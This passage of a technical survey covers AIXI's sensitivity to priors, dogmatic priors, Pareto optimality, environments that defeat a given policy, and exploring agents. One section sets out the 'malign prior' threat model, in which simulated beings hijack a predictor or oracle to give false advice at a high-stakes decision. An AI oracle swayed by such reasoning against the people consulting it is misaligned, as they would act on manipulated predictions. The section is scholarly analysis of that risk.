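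One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. The new measure puts 99% of its weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and the remaining 1% on an ordinary universal mixture. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

The same freedom to choose the prior can make a useless policy look intelligent. Suppose intelligence is measured with the dogmatic prior for the policy "do nothing". AIXI with that prior gets the highest score, and it does nothing until the future reward it expects from doing nothing is negligible. "Do nothing" therefore scores within any chosen margin of the maximum.

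Balanced Pareto optimality is equivalent to having the highest score, so it depends on the machine in the same way. The continuum of machine intelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe therefore has AIXI at its upper end only if the scale and the agent use the same machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes the measure for a different reason. It endorses judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a justification for the weights. Leike and Hutter's objection applies even to someone who accepts Occam's razor, because they must still choose a machine, and that choice determines which environments count as simple.

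### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Ordinary Pareto optimality does not weight environments, so it does not depend on the choice of universal machine. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one.

A policy that always pulls the left lever does better in environment A than one that always pulls the right lever. But it does not dominate that policy, because the class also contains an environment in which pulling the left lever first leads to hell and pulling the right lever first leads to heaven.

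The general proof builds such a "buddy environment" against any rival. If a rival dominates π, it must do better than π in some environment, so the two policies choose different actions after some history h. The buddy environment first replays the observations and rewards of h, whatever the agent does. It then sends the agent to heaven if the agent takes π's next action, and to hell otherwise. Both policies earn the same reward during the replay, and afterwards only π earns any. The rival therefore does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it dominates.

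The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. It also has only finitely many states, so the criterion is trivial in much smaller classes of environments. Leike extended the proof to policies that randomise. If π takes some action with probability 0.6 after h and the rival takes it with probability 0.5, a buddy environment that rewards that action still favours π.

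Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is correct, but it does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Researchers still cite the theorem. For example, *Quantum AIXI* (2025) introduces AIXI as Pareto optimal and self-optimising in Hutter's sense, although no policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments.

Every policy is Pareto optimal unless environments are weighted, and the weighted criterion depends on the choice of weights. Leike concluded that AIXI has no optimality property that is both nontrivial and objective. He wrote that this "seriously challenges" Hutter's claim of universal optimality, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds a new argument for its optimality.

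### A dogmatic agent in a maze

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements approximations of AIXI and several variants in JavaScript and tests them in small grid mazes. In the standard maze, the agent loses 1 point for each step it walks, and a hidden dispenser gives it 100 points with probability 0.75 each time it is on the dispenser's tile. The agents plan six steps ahead using random simulations.

Aslanides gave the agent a dogmatic prior under which the tiles next to its starting corner were very probably traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, but only 1 per step by waiting in the corner. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole simulation and never received a positive reward.

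This agent considered a small set of hand-built mazes, so the run illustrates the theorem rather than testing it. It also shows that the effect doesn't require an infinite class of environments or an especially bad hell, since a difference of 4 points per step was enough.

Less extreme choices also influenced the agents' behaviour. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared an agent that knew the maze's layout and was unsure only of the dispenser's location with one that had separate beliefs about each tile. The second agent explored more, since finding one dispenser did not stop it from expecting others. Aslanides's thesis reports a lower average reward for this agent, but the 2017 paper reports that it performed better. The experiments therefore show that the prior and the set of models matter, but not which choice is better.

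### The search for a natural machine

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine except to prove a theorem. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and hope the examples will help in the search for a natural one, but it is hard to say what "natural" means.

Müller had already tried to define which universal computers are natural. He proposed that unnatural ones are hard to emulate. The computer that prints the million coin flips needs only one bit to emulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate it. To turn this into a measure, he noted that a computer behaves like a different computer after reading the first bit of its input, so feeding in random bits produces a random walk from one universal computer to the next. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, the computers it visited most often would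 count as the most natural, and one could average over all machines, weighting each by its frequency.

Müller proved that a random walk among all universal computers does not settle into stable frequencies. He constructed an endless chain of computers, each of which turns into the next with a probability so close to 1 that a walk entering the chain may never leave it. He compared these computers to a virus, because each emulates many slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable frequencies, but relabelling all the output strings turns any such set into another with an equally good claim to be the natural one. Müller argued that, because of this ambiguity, no method will completely remove the dependence on the choice of machine. His argument does not rule out a weaker criterion that excludes only the worst machines.

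One such criterion would accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can emulate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that one then has to choose the reference machine. The criterion would also have to be very strict to exclude a dogmatic machine for a simple policy such as "do nothing", because the table shows that this machine and the ordinary one can emulate each other with short programs.

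Still, there is reason to think that ordinary programming languages do not produce dogmatic priors. A program for a hell copy has to contain the original environment, a description of π and an instruction to punish deviations. If the last two take 20 bits, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight, whereas in the lever example the copies needed ten times the weight of the originals. A copy that rewards deviations with heaven would take about as many bits, so the two would roughly balance. A dogmatic prior is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, although a machine that looks natural can still give weight to programs that contain scheming reasoners. A natural machine would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal either, because Orseau's theorem holds for every universal prior.

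According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory normally prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine, and they treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a good defence of this practice for prediction, which is that different Solomonoff priors converge as more data arrive. But two AIXIs with different priors may act differently from the first step and so never see the same data. Very few statements about AIXI's behaviour are true for every machine, because for every computable policy some machine makes AIXI imitate it.

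### Symmetric priors

Leike and Hutter mention but do not pursue a suggestion by Legg and Joel Veness to choose a symmetric prior, under which a random policy scores exactly one half. One way is to give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. Any policy that ignores what it observes, including "do nothing", then scores one half, because its gains in each environment are offset by equal losses in the mirror image.

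A symmetric prior can still be bad. For example, a prior could put 49.5% of its weight on permanent heaven, 49.5% on permanent hell, and 1% on an ordinary symmetric prior. Every policy would then score between 0.495 and 0.505, so "do nothing" would again be close to the maximum score, although the policies would rank in the same order as under the ordinary prior.

A dogmatic prior can also be symmetric. If the first reward in the hell copies is always 1, then in their mirror images the first reward is 0 and deviating from π leads to heaven. At the start, the prospects of heaven and hell balance. But an agent whose first reward is 1 can rule out all of these mirror images, which leaves only the prospect of hell for deviating.

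### An initial teaching phase

Another remedy is to have an operator control the agent's actions for a while and make it try actions it would otherwise avoid. In the lever example this works immediately. After one forced pull of the left lever, A\* and B\* predict rewards of 0 forever, so the first payout refutes both.

But we can design π and the hell copies with the lesson in mind. If the operator teaches for T steps, we can make the copies behave exactly like the originals for those T steps, whatever the agent does, and punish deviations from π only afterwards. Nothing that happens during the lesson can distinguish a copy from its original, so the copies still have 10/11 of the weight when it ends. This change requires only the extra bits needed to specify T.

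The result therefore depends on whether the prior or the length of the lesson is fixed first. For a given prior, the hell copies that start punishing after step T have less weight as T grows, so a long enough lesson can make the threat negligible. But the operator would have to know how dogmatic the prior is to choose that length. An agent that never entirely stops exploring does not need a teacher, but it is no longer Bayes-optimal. For instance, it might repeatedly draw an environment at random from its posterior and act as if that environment were the true one.

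### A horizon of one step

Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward. They describe such an agent as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

The predictor that gets every third bit right expects a reward of 0 when it is about to give an answer it knows to be wrong. A far-sighted agent would still risk losing the rewards for later correct guesses by switching to the other answer, but an agent with a horizon of one step has nothing to lose, so it switches if there is even a small chance that the other answer will earn a reward. The reward of 1 it then receives disproves the threat.

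This remedy depends on π's wrong answers earning nothing. In A\* and B\*, the left lever's reward is 0 from the first pull, so its immediate expected reward is only (0.8 + 0.2)/22, or about 0.045. The right lever's immediate expected reward is 0.5, so a one-step agent stays with it. But such an agent cannot plan, so a one-step horizon is no use in any task that requires giving up a reward now for a larger one later.

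### Classes without traps

Leike and Hutter name one notable exception to their results, ergodic Markov decision processes with a horizon that grows without limit. Hutter's positive result for this class holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight. The dogmatic construction fails here because it needs an environment with a permanent hell, which an ergodic process cannot contain.

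Every environment the agent considers possible must be ergodic, not just the true one. The two levers form an ergodic process, and an agent that considers only ergodic processes eventually finds the better lever if its horizon grows. AIXI considers every computable environment, including the hell copies, so with a dogmatic prior it can stay on the worse lever forever.

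## Hypotheses in the prior that reason strategically

Somebody has to build a dogmatic prior on purpose, but an ordinary universal prior may go wrong without any tampering, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post. In his argument, some of the prior's short programs simulate worlds containing intelligent beings who may try to influence whoever relies on the prior. Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), where "malign" means that such beings control much of the prior's weight when an important prediction is due. If the argument is right, even prediction is less safe than it has seemed so far. Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a bad universal machine because its total error is finite, but if these beings can choose when an error happens, a single one may be enough to achieve their aim.

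### How beings inside a program could steer a prediction

The universal prior weights programs by length alone, so a short program keeps its weight even if it would take trillions of years to run. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Programmers have written it in 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu guesses that specifying a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves would take 8 more bytes. He guesses another 2 for a rule that reads output from the grid, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. His total is about 16 bytes, though he allows for a range of 10 to 1,000.

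Suppose that such beings spread through their universe, master its physics and find that a very short program describes it. They can then infer that their behaviour affects the universal prior, because a short program can simulate their universe and output whatever they write in a particular place. They look for civilisations elsewhere that use a universal prior to make important decisions, and work out what data the predictor there will have received. They write the same data, bit by bit, in the places a short program is most likely to read, then write a false continuation when they reach the decision they want to influence.

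*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the prior that might attract the simulators. A person is going to think for a year in a sealed room and then write something down. Other people ask the predictor for that text in advance. If most of the predictor's weight were on the simulators' program, those people would act on a text that the simulators had written.

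A hell copy is longer than its original because it needs an added instruction to deviate after some point. The simulators' program also predicts correctly at first and then deviates, but Xu argues that it needs no such instruction to make it longer than an honest program. It specifies only a universe and a rule for reading output, and the deviation comes from plans that the inhabitants make. He compares this to a programming language that ignores every character not repeated ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to use a command that runs ordinary Python code, so nearly all its short programs bypass any safeguards the outer language has.

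### Counting the bits

The conclusion depends on whether the simulators' program is shorter than an honest program that predicts the same data. Wei Dai, whom Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), wrote out the comparison for two universes with the same laws of physics:

honest program = laws + our starting conditions + pointer to our planet

simulators' program = laws + their starting conditions + pointer to their simulation of us

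The laws add the same complexity to both hypotheses, so they don't affect which one is simpler. The simulators' technology adds no complexity of its own, because it develops out of their starting conditions. If the two sets of starting conditions are about equally complex, only the pointers determine which hypothesis is simpler.

An honest program has to pick out one sensor in the universe, at the right time, and specify how to turn its physical state into bits. Under the prior, the data could have come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The simulators care only about predictors that inform important decisions, so they have far fewer targets. Wyeth is unsure how many bits this saves, because an honest program could also restrict itself to places with intelligent life, and describing intelligence cannot take many more bits than describing a simple universe that produces it.

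Suppose, for illustration, that specifying either universe takes 300 bits and pointing to our sensor takes another 200, so the honest program has 500 bits. The simulators' program has 410: 300 for their universe, 40 to specify where to read, 10 because only one such civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, and 60 because that civilisation divides its effort among 2⁶⁰ predictions. The odds are then 2⁹⁰ to 1 in favour of the simulators. Both programs predict the same data until the simulators' program deviates, so no observation before then changes these odds. If the civilisation instead divided its effort among 2¹⁶⁰ predictions, the simulators' program would need 510 bits, and the odds would be about a thousand to one in favour of the honest program.

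Xu's own comparison is cruder. He guesses that the data a predictor has seen before an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information about the situation, so 1,000 bytes for the simulators' universe seem negligible by comparison. But both programs must account for the same data, so the million bytes give neither an advantage.

### An attempt at an estimate

Christiano and Michael Cohen, first author of the paper with the risky action, give the most detailed accounting in the comments on Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). Cohen's main objection was that beings inside a program cannot see its output. For every program that writes a 1 under some condition, an equally long one writes a 0, and the beings cannot tell which program is running or which part of their world it reads.

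Christiano answered that the beings can guess where the program reads its output, and can write in many places at once, for example in the most energetic events in their universe. Most guesses would fail, but a program is also very unlikely to read from a camera on Earth, and only the relative odds matter. The attempt could also require few resources. If a civilisation makes it with a probability of only 1%, the penalty is equivalent to making its program about 7 bits longer.

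Cohen also introduced another competing program, which searches directly for important predictions and reproduces their data honestly. It would share the simulators' advantage in choosing targets, but it would contain nobody who might decide to deviate. He estimated the lengths as follows, with ranges for what he thought his estimates might be after an hour's work.

| What the program has to cover | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
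|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not begun before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which output they control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate the data of important predictors | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Alternative: a direct search for important predictions | 30 | 18–100 |

The simulators need 96 bits in total, so the honest search would be 66 bits shorter. Christiano replied that a program could instead search many worlds for patterns that beings had written on purpose, which would replace the first three rows. He expected this search to be the simpler of the two. Cohen agreed that it would save many bits and estimated that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The remaining 20 bits represent a guess that one civilisation in a million would try, which Christiano found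 surprisingly low. Each bit doubles the odds, and the estimates changed by dozens of bits in one conversation, so they do not settle which program is shorter.

The argument rests partly on theorems and partly on conjecture. One theorem is that a universal prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis, including ones that predict correctly for a billion steps and then deviate. Another is that the relative odds of two hypotheses stay the same as long as their predictions do. The rest is conjecture. It assumes that intelligent beings come to control the right parts of some simple universe, want to influence other worlds, and can identify a target, and that their program is shorter than competing programs that do not deviate. Wyeth, a former sceptic, concluded in April 2025 that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed" but guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice.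 *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate that Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, lists no later contribution.

### Why one error is enough

The bound on a predictor's total error holds even if the prior is malign. In the invented example, the honest program is 500 bits long, so the predictor's total excess surprise is at most 500 bits. About 410 of these accumulate while the predictor learns to predict the data as well as the simulators' program does. When the simulators deviate, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰, which adds another 90 bits and brings the total to about 500, as the bound allows. The outcome refutes the simulators' program, which loses all its weight, but the predictor has already made the false prediction.

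The bound counts errors without weighting them by the harm they do. A wrong forecast of tomorrow's rain counts as much as an equally confident wrong answer about the safety of a new reactor. If a single error can do unlimited harm, a limit on the number of errors does not limit the harm, and simulators who can choose when to cause an error will choose a moment when it does great harm. A commenter on Wyeth's post made this point against a defender of the bounds, and added that a hypothesis can also make false predictions about actions that the agent is unlikely to take. Those predictions never count as errors because nothing tests them, and the threat of hell in a dogmatic prior survives for the same reason.

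Repeated deception is harder because the simulators' hypothesis has to specify when they deviate, and a short description can pick out few moments. Wyeth infers that a predictor eventually learns that it is not in a simulation of this kind, though the threat could influence it for many years, particularly around important decisions. Wei Dai replies that the simulators can abandon each simulation after intervening and start another from the latest unaltered data, so their weight need not decline.

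### Costs and rivals

Simulating other civilisations takes computing power that the simulators could use for something else. Xu answers that they can share the computation across many worlds, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe has to be simple and yet produce intelligent life fairly early, since a late starting time for the output may take many bits to specify. Xu had pointed out that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, but the simulators also have to be ready at the time such a number specifies. Wyeth also says that they must care a great deal about worlds they can never visit, and that they may have to coordinate with other simulators.

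Without coordination, rivals with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence, and if they foresaw this, none of them would try. Xu doubts that they would be evenly matched. Weight in the prior falls so steeply with program length that the simplest universe may dominate, and few civilisations may care about any given decision. Even a hundred equal rivals could share the influence if each tried with a probability of 1%.

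### Does an approximation inherit the problem?

No computer can compute the universal prior, and the simulators live in a computable universe. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) how the simulators could then simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical approximation favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it predicts anything is extremely slow. The simulators therefore cannot both compute a prior and influence it. Timing is also a problem, because if the approximation runs the simulators' own program, they have to simulate themselves to see which of their outputs it reads. That simulation always lags behind, so they would find the output that mattered long after they had produced it.

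Several replies argued that rough reasoning could be enough. A chess program can play well with a crude model of its opponent's later moves, and an expert on a panel can guess whom the government will trust without simulating the government. nostalgebraist answered that in a system that refers to itself, each level of approximation contains a coarser one, and the errors may change the result completely. No one in the exchange produced a formal model that could be used to settle the question.

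In a review under Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the problem is not peculiar to Solomonoff's prior. In Kosoy's view, a learner is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to estimate which civilisations would simulate it. It does not have to run their universes. Wyeth likewise traces the weakness to the fact that Solomonoff's predictor does not expect to be part of the world it predicts. This makes it surprising that its data come from a predictor's sensors, and the simulation hypothesis explains that fact with little added complexity.

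David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) gives a version without Solomonoff's prior. Humanity asks an honest AI oracle whether its president will be more satisfied in ten years after fighting a group of aliens or after accepting their demands. The oracle calculates that simulated oracles in its position outnumber real ones, and that most simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Those simulators would show the oracle a satisfied president only if humanity gave in, so it predicts that giving in will satisfy the president.

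Matolcsi's remedy is to weight each possibility by its stakes. Suppose the oracle is in a simulation with probability 99.9%, but the decision matters a million times more in the real world. The real case then counts about a thousand times as much as the simulated one, and the oracle should advise as if it were in the real world. This leaves the prior malign but changes how people use it. Matolcsi thinks none of this is likely to matter in practice in the near or intermediate term.

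Other repairs change the prior. The speed prior penalises programs for long running times, which counts against simulated universes. Xu warns that some simulators might still be fast enough to dominate, and that a fast program can search for and run slower ones. He also suggests choosing the universal machine using historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate. The simulators benefit from aiming at machines on which their own universe has a short program, but they could then no longer tell which machine a predictor uses. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits them, so this would remove 20 to 30 bits of their advantage. That would reverse a 15-bit lead, but not the 90-bit lead in the example.

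## Environments built to defeat a given policy

Orseau's theorem covers only Bayes-optimal agents, so it leaves open whether some other agent could learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter answered much of this question with a three-part theorem. Each part takes a policy and describes an environment where that policy does not learn to act optimally. The environments are computable and deterministic, so the history and the latest action determine the next observation and reward. The policies are also deterministic, and parts of the theorem do not hold for some later agents that act at random.

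### Rewarding whatever the policy avoids

The simplest construction shows that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. Given a computable policy π, the environment runs π on the history so far. It gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes the action π would take, and 1 otherwise. Under every discount function, π has a value of 0 at every step, while a policy that always differs from π has a value of 1, so the shortfall is as large as possible.

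The environment's program needs only a copy of π and a comparison, so it is computable whenever π is. The construction does not work against an uncomputable policy such as AIXI, because an environment that had to run AIXI would also be uncomputable and so fall outside the class.

The result looks serious because every agent that anyone can build is computable. Lattimore and Hutter argue that the hostile environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world does not usually work against an agent like this. An environment that contains another learner might, and they warn that this could lead to an arms race in which each side has to become more complex than the other. They think some computable policy may be weakly optimal in an extremely large class of environments, though not in the class of all computable ones.

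They also asked whether a computable policy could succeed if it had access to random numbers, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple change to the proof rules out strong optimality for computable policies that randomise. For example, the environment can reward the action that the policy is least likely to take. With two actions, the policy then earns at most about 1/2 per step, while the best possible reward is 1.

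### A reward behind a run of bad actions

Another part of the theorem shows that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof starts with an environment μ in which the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A run of downs counts as long if it covers just over a quarter of the discount weight that remains when it begins. With a discount factor of 0.9, three downs make a long run, because 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

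At the start of a long run, the policy's value in μ is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. A strongly optimal policy's value must converge to 1/2, so after some step T it never makes another long run.

A second environment ν is identical to μ before T. From T on, up still pays 1/2 and down still pays 0, until the agent makes a long run of downs. The last down of that run pays 1, and so does every down after it. The policy never makes such a run, so it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ, takes the same actions and has a value of at most 1/2. Taking down forever would be worth at least 3/4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the run is three downs long, so the first two steps pay 0, every later step pays 1, and the value is 0.9² = 0.81.

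The shortfall in ν is therefore at least 1/4 at every step from T on, so a policy that is strongly optimal in μ is not even weakly optimal in ν. To discover the hidden reward, the policy would have to keep making long runs in μ too, and each one would reduce its value to 3/8 or less. Orseau's proof depends on how a Bayesian agent weighs losses and gains, but this argument applies regardless of why the policy stops exploring.

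A program for ν needs T and the length of a long run at each step, but not the policy π. So ν is computable even if π is not, as long as the discount function is computable. Lattimore and Hutter think strong optimality is probably possible under some uncomputable discount functions, but only rather pathological ones.

### A horizon that grows with age

A weakly optimal policy may keep making long exploratory runs forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Under geometric discounting, a run that covers a given share of the remaining discount weight always takes the same number of steps, so the policy only has to make such runs less and less often. Under the discount 1/(k(k+1)), the steps from t to 2t − 1 carry exactly half of the weight that remains at step t, so a run that covers half of the remaining weight takes about as many steps as the agent has already taken.

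Lattimore and Hutter use this to show that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under this discount. In their new environment μ, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/4. Suppose a policy takes down from step 1,000 to step 2,000. Its value is below 7/16 for the first half of that run, so its average value over the first 2,000 steps is below 1/2 − 1/64, however well it did before. If the policy keeps making such runs, each from some step t to step 2t, its average value keeps dropping below that level and cannot converge to 1/2.

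A weakly optimal policy therefore makes only finitely many runs in which it takes down from some step t to step 2t. The environment ν is identical to μ until the last of these runs ends. After that, an agent that completes another such run receives 1 for every later down. Taking down forever is then worth 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8, but the policy never makes another run, so it never receives the higher reward and its value stays at least 1/8 below optimal.

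In Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, a growing horizon helps because it makes the reward lost to exploring an ergodic process negligible. But some computable environments require an amount of exploration proportional to the horizon, so the loss never becomes negligible. According to Leike, Lattimore later proved that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age.

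Legg and Hutter suggested avoiding discounting by considering only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so that an agent could maximise the total. Lattimore and Hutter point out that all of their negative results still hold in this setting, but their positive result for geometric discounting does not.

### The common recipe

To defeat a policy, one first finds an environment μ in which the policy must stop doing something to be optimal. One then builds a second environment ν that matches μ on everything the policy will see, but in which whatever the policy has stopped doing leads to a large reward. Orseau's counterexample has the same form. The hell copies in the dogmatic prior use a similar match, but hide a punishment instead of a reward.

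The construction requires the policy to stop exploring for a whole effective horizon at a time, and whoever builds ν must know when this happens. An agent can avoid the first condition by exploring forever, if the standard of optimality allows it. An agent that acts at random can also avoid the second, because no step is certain to be the last on which it explores.

### Exploring in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter's agent is weakly optimal under geometric discounting in all deterministic computable environments. It keeps a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that is consistent with its history. At each step k, with probability 1/k, it also starts to explore by acting at random for about log k steps.

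Suppose the agent has settled on an environment whose optimal policy does badly in the true one. During some burst, its random actions will match the truly optimal ones for a whole effective horizon. The rewards will then contradict the agent's model, and it will move on to the next environment on the list. The bursts must keep getting longer because the agent does not know in advance how much of the future it must test, but they take up little time. With natural logarithms, the agent explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps.

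This agent is uncomputable because no program can list all the computable environments and no others. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the agent if the environments were restricted to a smaller class that a program can list, such as finite deterministic Markov decision processes with rational rewards.

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, plans its exploration. Leike describes it as a combination of AIXI and an agent that seeks only information. BayesExp calculates the expected change in its posterior under the most informative plan for the next effective horizon. If that change exceeds a threshold ε(t), which slowly falls to zero, it follows the plan for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal action and calculates again. In the earlier example, after the risky action fails at step 100, BayesExp, unlike AIXI, tries it again once the threshold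 falls below the small expected change in its posterior.

BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class that contains the true environment, even if outcomes are random, provided that the horizon divided by the exploration threshold ε(t) grows more slowly than the agent's age. A suitable threshold exists whenever the horizon itself grows more slowly than the agent's age. Roughly, this is because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the number of exploration phases is at most proportional to 1/ε(t), and each phase lasts one horizon. With a threshold of 0.01 and a horizon of 459 steps, exploring takes about 46,000 steps per unit of information, a negligible share of a life of many millions of steps.

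BayesExp cannot be strongly optimal because it is deterministic. It also cannot be computable for the class of all computable environments, but Leike constructed a weakly optimal agent that, unlike AIXI, is limit computable. A program can produce successive guesses at such an agent's next action that eventually settle on the right one, although it cannot detect when this has happened.

### Drawing an environment at random

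A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment during one effective horizon, and then draws again. Thompson proposed the method for bandit problems in 1933. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that the method is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected shortfall at step t goes to zero as t grows. Equivalently, the probability of a shortfall larger than any fixed amount goes to zero.

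Suppose that the risky action in the earlier example starts to yield reward at step 200, and that the agent's last attempt failed at step 100. At step 300, a Thompson sampling agent has about a 0.6% chance of drawing an environment in which the risky action already yields reward, and this chance rises towards 1/103 over time. Eventually the agent draws such an environment, takes the risky action and receives a reward of 1. This rules out ν∞, the environment in which the risky action never yields reward, so the agent keeps taking the risky action from then on.

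If the true environment is ν∞, the same draws lead the agent to take the risky action for a whole horizon and receive nothing. After a failure at step m, the chance that a draw leads to another such episode is at most 1/(m+3), so the episodes become rarer but never stop. At the start of each episode, the agent's value is close to 0 when it could be 1/2. The shortfall therefore doesn't converge to zero, although its expectation does. Leike uses a similar example to prove that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In that example, the agent completes a useless detour when it should have turned back.

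The proof of optimality in mean extends the theorem that an agent's predictions about its own behaviour become accurate. A Thompson sampling agent always has some chance of following the optimal policy for any environment that keeps a positive posterior weight, so its predictions about all of these policies have to become accurate too. An environment that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent follows its optimal policy and receives less, while one that predicts too little loses weight when the agent samples a better environment and receives more.

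The theorem holds in any countable class that contains the true environment and for every discount function, including 1/(k(k+1)). It does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's result, because convergence in mean lets the agent explore for an entire horizon at any age, as long as the probability of doing so goes to zero. Randomness is essential because, for a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, convergence in mean is the same as ordinary convergence, which Lattimore and Hutter ruled out. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but convergence in mean does not imply weak optimality, and Leike left open whether Thompson sampling has it.

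Leike and colleagues also proved that the agent's regret grows more slowly than time if it can recover from its mistakes and the discount function meets some minor conditions.

An agent that meets these guarantees can expect much less reward, under its own prior, than a Bayes-optimal agent. Leike considers n bandits, all equally likely, in which the first lever always gives a reward of 1 − ε. In each bandit, one of n other levers gives 1 and the rest give 0. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and forgoes a total reward of 1. A Thompson sampling agent tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and forgoes about 50.

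Leike notes that optimism can also produce asymptotically optimal agents, as Peter Sunehag and Hutter showed. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in whichever of the remaining environments it could earn the most reward. If the class is finite and deterministic, the agent rules out at least one environment each time it earns less than it expected, so it is eventually right about what it can earn. With infinitely many environments, the agent's optimism has to be limited. In ν∞, there is always another environment in which the risky action starts to yield reward at the current step, so a purely optimistic agent would take the risky action forever and earn nothing.

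### Exploring with vanishing probability

A Thompson sampling agent commits to possibly bad actions for a whole horizon, so its value drops repeatedly. An agent can avoid these drops by randomizing at every step. In the environment where three downs in a row unlock a reward, suppose a policy takes down with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 1/10 at step 1,000 and 1/100 at step 1,000,000. Because this probability goes to zero, the policy's value in μ converges to 1/2, even when measured just after a down. But the probability of three downs in a row is about 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity, so the policy makes infinitely many such runs. There is therefore no last run after which ν could differ from μ without the policy encountering the difference.

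The result depends on how quickly the probability of down decreases. If the policy took the action down with probability 1/t, it would still do so infinitely often, but the probability of three in a row would be about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so runs of three would eventually stop and the recipe would work again.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), explores in this way in every computable environment, including ones with random outcomes. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to gain as much information as possible. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with a probability proportional to the information expected from it, capped at 1/(m²(m+1)). If it chooses no expedition, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Inq chooses again at every step, so it completes a three-step expedition only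 if it chooses that expedition three times in a row. For m = 3 the cap is 1/36, so the probability of completing the expedition is at most 1 in 46,656.

Inq's prior has finite entropy, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. Its probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, as does the information it could still gain from an expedition of any given length. Eventually, the agent can predict the results of every course of action over any fixed number of steps, not just its own. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability one, its value converges to the best achievable, so Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal.

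The proof requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting. An unbounded horizon could grow faster than the agent learns to predict that far ahead. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have not proved it.

They also compared an approximation of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in Aslanides's maze software, averaging over 50 runs. All three did about equally well in 10-by-10 mazes, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling in 20-by-20 mazes. The agents planned only six steps ahead, so when the Thompson sampling agent drew an environment with the dispenser farther away than that, it wandered at random. The difference therefore reflects shallow planning and is weak evidence about the guarantees.

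### Predicting returns without a model

All of these agents learn a model of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that instead predicts the return of each available action directly from its history. The return is the discounted reward that will follow the action. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a constant probability τ it picks an action at random.

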